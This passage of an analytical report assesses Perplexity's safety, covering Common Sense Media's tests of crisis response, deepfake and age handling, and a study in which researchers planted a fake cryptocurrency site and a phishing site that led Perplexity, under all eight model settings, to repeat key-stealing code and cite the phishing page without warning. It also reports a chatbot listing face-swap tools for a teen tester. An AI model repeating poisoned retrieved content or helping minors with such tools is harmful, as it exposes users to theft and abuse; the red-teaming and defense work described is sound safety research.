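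These percentages may come from as few as 18 situations, with 5 full passes, 4 partial passes and 9 failures. The margin of error on the failure rate would then be about 23 percentage points either way. Even a true failure rate near the bottom of that range, about one in four, would be worrying in a product that accepts users from the age of 13.

### Losing the context of a conversation

Common Sense Media considers lost context the most serious problem it found in crisis conversations. In its clearest example, a tester disclosed suicidal thoughts and asked for help hiding self-harm. Default chat and Health mode both urged the tester to get emergency help. The tester then asked a factual question about household poisons. Default chat mentioned the earlier disclosure but answered the question. Health mode declined to answer and gave a crisis line.

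Default chat referred to the first message, so the software evidently hadn't dropped it from the conversation. In another exchange, a tester described injuring themselves and then asked for products to hide the scars. Default chat replied with a shopping list on both free and paid accounts, and may have ignored the disclosure completely.

A benchmark that sends one prompt at a time can't detect this failure. A parent who wants to make a kitchen safe might ask the same question about poisons, so a test of over-refusal would probably count an answer as correct. To do well on both tests, a chatbot has to answer the parent and refuse the teenager, which it can only do by using what each of them said earlier.

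### Deepfakes and age limits

Most of the crisis tests measured whether Perplexity gave enough help. The 33 prompts about synthetic media came closer to testing refusals, and Perplexity failed about 11 of them. For example, after asking about sextortion and sexual images shared without consent, a tester asked about tools for swapping faces in videos. Perplexity returned a ranked list and stressed how easy the products were to use. It also answered a question about how much audio is needed to clone a voice. When it warned about misuse, it did so after giving the instructions.

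Some people will disagree with Common Sense Media's view that a chatbot should refuse every request about these tools, because film students and game developers ask about them too. The case for refusing is stronger when the user is 15 and has just been asking about sexual extortion. All of Perplexity's answers to victims of deepfakes met the institute's criteria, which included advice to save the evidence before asking a website to remove the images.

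Perplexity did not appear to take the user's age into account. It discussed pornography in detail with the 15-year-old's account and cited directories of pornographic sites. It blocked explicit sexual role play but engaged in romantic role play when the tester presented it as fiction. Its responses also didn't change when testers hinted or said outright that they were younger than 15.

Sonar's training is unlikely to explain this. A model can apply stricter limits to teenagers only if the product gives it the user's age, and OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to use such information. Perplexity collected the tester's age at sign-up. If it never passed the age to the model, even a frontier model with intact safety training would have treated the tester as an adult.

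### Accurate answers

Perplexity rejected every question with a false premise, such as one about an event that never happened, in every mode the testers tried. AI Overview rejected about half of these questions, and AI Mode about three-quarters. Perplexity's default chat mode answered all 25 questions about well-established facts correctly, but was fully accurate on only 70% of questions about news from the previous few days.

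On standard tests of bias, toxicity and ethics, Common Sense Media gave Perplexity an average of 4.64 out of 5, compared with about 4 for each of Google's features. The exception was a test of gender stereotypes about jobs, where Perplexity scored 3.3 and Google's features scored 4.78 and 5.

These strengths fit Perplexity's stated aims in training Sonar, but accuracy is not a reliable sign of safety. In Zhan and colleagues' experiments, the model they trained with PPO gave more harmful answers as it became more accurate.

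### Free and paid accounts

Standard searches on free accounts all run on Sonar. For a paid search, Perplexity can choose among several models and doesn't say which one it used, so the paid tests can't show how Sonar behaves. Common Sense Media came closest to testing Sonar directly when it sent the 114 crisis prompts to default chat on free accounts in late July. Perplexity gave a referral 93% of the time on free accounts and 94% on paid ones, a difference of about one prompt.

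If the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples, the 95% margin of error on the difference is:

1.96 × √(0.93 × 0.07 ÷ 114 + 0.94 × 0.06 ÷ 114) ≈ 6 percentage points

The free service could therefore be anywhere from about 7 points worse than the paid one to about 5 points better. Both accounts got the same prompts, so the range is probably a little narrower than this.

The institute says the result suggests that Perplexity's failures "are not simply a limitation of cheaper models". This goes further than the evidence, because Perplexity may also have used Sonar for many of the paid searches, in which case the test mostly compared Sonar with itself. Both scores are also close to the maximum, so the test could not have shown much difference between models.

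Free accounts also get a small daily allowance of the searches that paying customers get, so other models may have given some of the free answers. This probably didn't change the result much. The testers ran the 114 prompts over seven days, or about 16 a day. Suppose, for illustration, that the allowance was three a day and other models gave referrals for all 21 of those prompts. Sonar would then have given a referral for 85 of the other 93, or 91%.

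Sonar therefore seems to be good at noticing that someone needs help. But recognizing a crisis is a different skill from refusing a harmful request, and the testers compared free and paid accounts only on crisis response. They ran none of the synthetic-media prompts on a free account. Sonar could give referrals as often as Claude does and still be much more willing to explain how to track someone's phone. The similar scores are weak evidence that Sonar is not worse at crisis response, and almost no evidence about its other safeguards.

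### The same service in Health mode

A second comparison within the same product is between Perplexity's default chat and its Health mode, which limits the search to medical literature. On identical prompts about suicide and self-harm, Health mode gave a crisis line 88% of the time and default chat 50%. The gap is probably too big to be due to chance. Even if the test used only 16 prompts, so that Health mode gave 14 crisis lines and default chat 8, the margin of error would be about 29 points, less than the 38-point gap.

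The wording of the prompts can't explain this difference. Perplexity may give Health mode different instructions or use a different model for health questions, or the medical sources may mention crisis lines more often. If the same model answered in both modes, the weak results in default chat came largely from how Perplexity built the product. Anthropic's tests with and without a system prompt show that instructions alone can have an effect of this size.

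Perplexity already had a safer way to handle these conversations, Health mode, but didn't make it the default. Common Sense Media points out a trade-off, since Health mode also invites users to connect their personal health data. Like default chat, Health mode sometimes gave crisis resources that were wrong or that the user couldn't reach.

Learn Step-by-Step, a feature meant to give students hints instead of answers, withheld the answer 80% of the time when it was on, but it turned on automatically for only 5 of 80 homework prompts. Special modes aren't always safer than default chat. Perplexity's Academic mode completed 83% of the assignments, slightly more than default chat did.

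### Are Perplexity's safeguards "additive"?

According to Ars Technica, Perplexity says its safeguards always add to those of the underlying model. A subscriber who chooses Claude would then get both Claude's protections and Perplexity's. If so, Perplexity would seem to be at least as safe as any chatbot that runs the same model.

That doesn't follow, even if the claim is true. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to a share *m* of harmful requests, and Perplexity's filters catch a share *c* of those answers:

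harmful rate = m × (1 − c)

If *m* stays the same, adding a filter can only lower the harmful rate. But *m* depends on the model and on what Perplexity does with it. The filters in these invented examples all catch half of the harmful answers:

| Case | Model's harmful rate (*m*) | Rate after Perplexity's filters |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model, unaffected by search | 4% | 2% |
| Same model, less cautious when it searches | 10% | 5% |
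| Weaker search-tuned model | 30% | 15% |

The frontier model alone gives harmful answers 4% of the time, and the user is safer than with that model only in the first case. The second case is realistic because laboratory tests found that retrieved text made several models, including GPT-4o, less safe. The third case would apply to Sonar if its safeguards are weak.

When Perplexity runs Claude through the API, it also doesn't get the system prompt from Anthropic's app. Claude Fable 5.1's rate of harmful responses was about eleven times higher without that prompt. To match the rate with the prompt, Perplexity's own instructions and filters would have to prevent about 91% of the harmful responses.

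For Sonar, it is unclear what "the underlying model" means. If it means the Llama model that Perplexity started with, search training may have removed some of that model's protections before Perplexity added any of its own. If it means Sonar itself, the claim could be true however unsafe Sonar is, because a filter adds protection even to a very unsafe model.

The best public evidence on how much Perplexity's added safeguards help is CCDH's test, in which Perplexity assisted in 100% of its responses, according to ASIS International. Whichever models wrote those responses, the added safeguards didn't prevent any of them from counting as assistance. A simple, direct test would be to send the same harmful requests to Claude through Anthropic's API, with search on, and to Perplexity with Claude selected. If Perplexity's safeguards add protection that matters to users, Perplexity should give fewer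 harmful answers.

### Harm that comes from a web page

In CCDH's test and in the deepfake prompts, the user asked for something harmful, but a search product can also expose users to harm they didn't ask for. For example, an answer about where to download a messaging app could link to a fake site that installs malware. Safety training that teaches refusals gives little protection in such cases, because the model has no reason to refuse the request. The product has to detect the malicious page or avoid retrieving it.

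*Unsafe LLM-Based Search* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a developer who lost about $2,500 in November 2024 after using code from ChatGPT Search. The code sent his private key to a fake website, and thieves emptied his account within 30 minutes.

The researchers tested seven AI search products for this kind of harm. They began with about 24,000 web addresses from three databases of malicious sites and removed any that were dead or unsuitable. GPT-4o described each remaining site in five keywords. Further checks left 325 sites, and the researchers picked 100 at random. They searched for each site's keywords in every product, first as a plain list and then as a natural question. They checked the links in the answers by hand because the products offered no way to automate this.

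An answer was "high risk" if it cited a malicious site without any warning. This table shows how many of the 100 searches led to a high-risk answer in the first version of the study, from early 2025:

| Product | List of keywords | Natural question |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Search | 12 | 5 |
| Copilot | 14 | 11 |
| Doubao | 10 | 18 |
| Perplexity Pro | 26 | 18 |
| TextCortex | 34 | 29 |
| Kimi | 32 | 40 |
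| Grok | 41 | 44 |

In total, 24% of the searches led to a high-risk answer with either kind of query. The team chose keywords that described known malicious sites, so this figure doesn't measure the risk of ordinary searches. Entering a web address directly was riskier. When the team gave Perplexity 21 malicious addresses that it had previously listed only among its sources, Perplexity cited 14 of them in its answers without a warning.

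Perplexity did worse than ChatGPT but better than Grok, so coming from a frontier developer didn't guarantee a good result. Luo and colleagues tested Perplexity's paid Pro Search, which can run on several models, so the Perplexity figures aren't results for Sonar.

ChatGPT retrieved about three malicious pages per search, more than Perplexity, but cited only 13% of them in its answers. Perplexity cited 71% of the malicious pages it retrieved. This suggests that ChatGPT was better at leaving malicious pages out of its answers, though part of the difference may be that it lists many more sources per search and cites a smaller share of them overall.

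The companies seem to have improved their products since then. Luo and colleagues reported in their slides for the August 2025 USENIX Security conference that AI search products had become safer than traditional search engines after the team told the companies about the problem.

### Eight models in one product

The same study included a small test more directly relevant to Sonar. Luo and colleagues built a website for an invented cryptocurrency platform, with instructions for programmers that would have sent a user's private key to a stranger. They then asked Perplexity about the platform with eight different model settings. Two were the earlier search-tuned models Sonar Large and Sonar Huge, and the others included OpenAI's o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok-2.

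Perplexity repeated the dangerous code with all eight settings and never gave a warning. In a second test, the team built an "official" site for another invented subject and a phishing site that imitated it. Perplexity treated the phishing site as the real one with all eight settings, and it took information from the official site only with GPT-4o mini and Grok-2.

This comparison keeps the product the same and changes only the model, which the Common Sense Media tests couldn't do. The frontier models did no better than the search-tuned ones, so Sonar's training probably wasn't the cause of these failures. But the team tested only one fake site of each kind and invented both subjects, so Perplexity could find almost nothing else about them. With a real company, a stronger model might notice that a fake site contradicts several genuine ones. The test also didn't measure refusals, since the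 user never asked for anything harmful.

### Checking the links before the user sees them

Luo and colleagues also built a defense that runs on the user's side after the search product has answered. A language model scans the answer for signs of phishing, malware and other risks, while a separate program checks each link. The language model then adds warnings and suggests safer sites.

The team tested the first version on 70 high-risk answers, ten from each product. Instructions to a language model, without the link checker, left 64 of them at high risk. The full defense left 12, including one of the ten from Perplexity.

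The link checker in that version flagged too many harmless links to be practical. It wrongly flagged 368, which the team reports as 34% of harmless links, but 368 is 34% of all 1,069 links. The figures for Grok are inconsistent, because they include more risky links than total links. In the other six products, the checker flagged 306 of about 550 harmless links, or more than half. A user who sees that many false warnings may start to ignore the real ones.

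For the published version, Luo and colleagues switched to GPT-4.1 and tested other ways to check links. The most accurate was a language model that reads the page's code, according to their appendix on the software. The new defense reduces the available information by about 10.7%, according to their abstract. A search company could run similar checks before showing an answer, so users wouldn't have to install anything.
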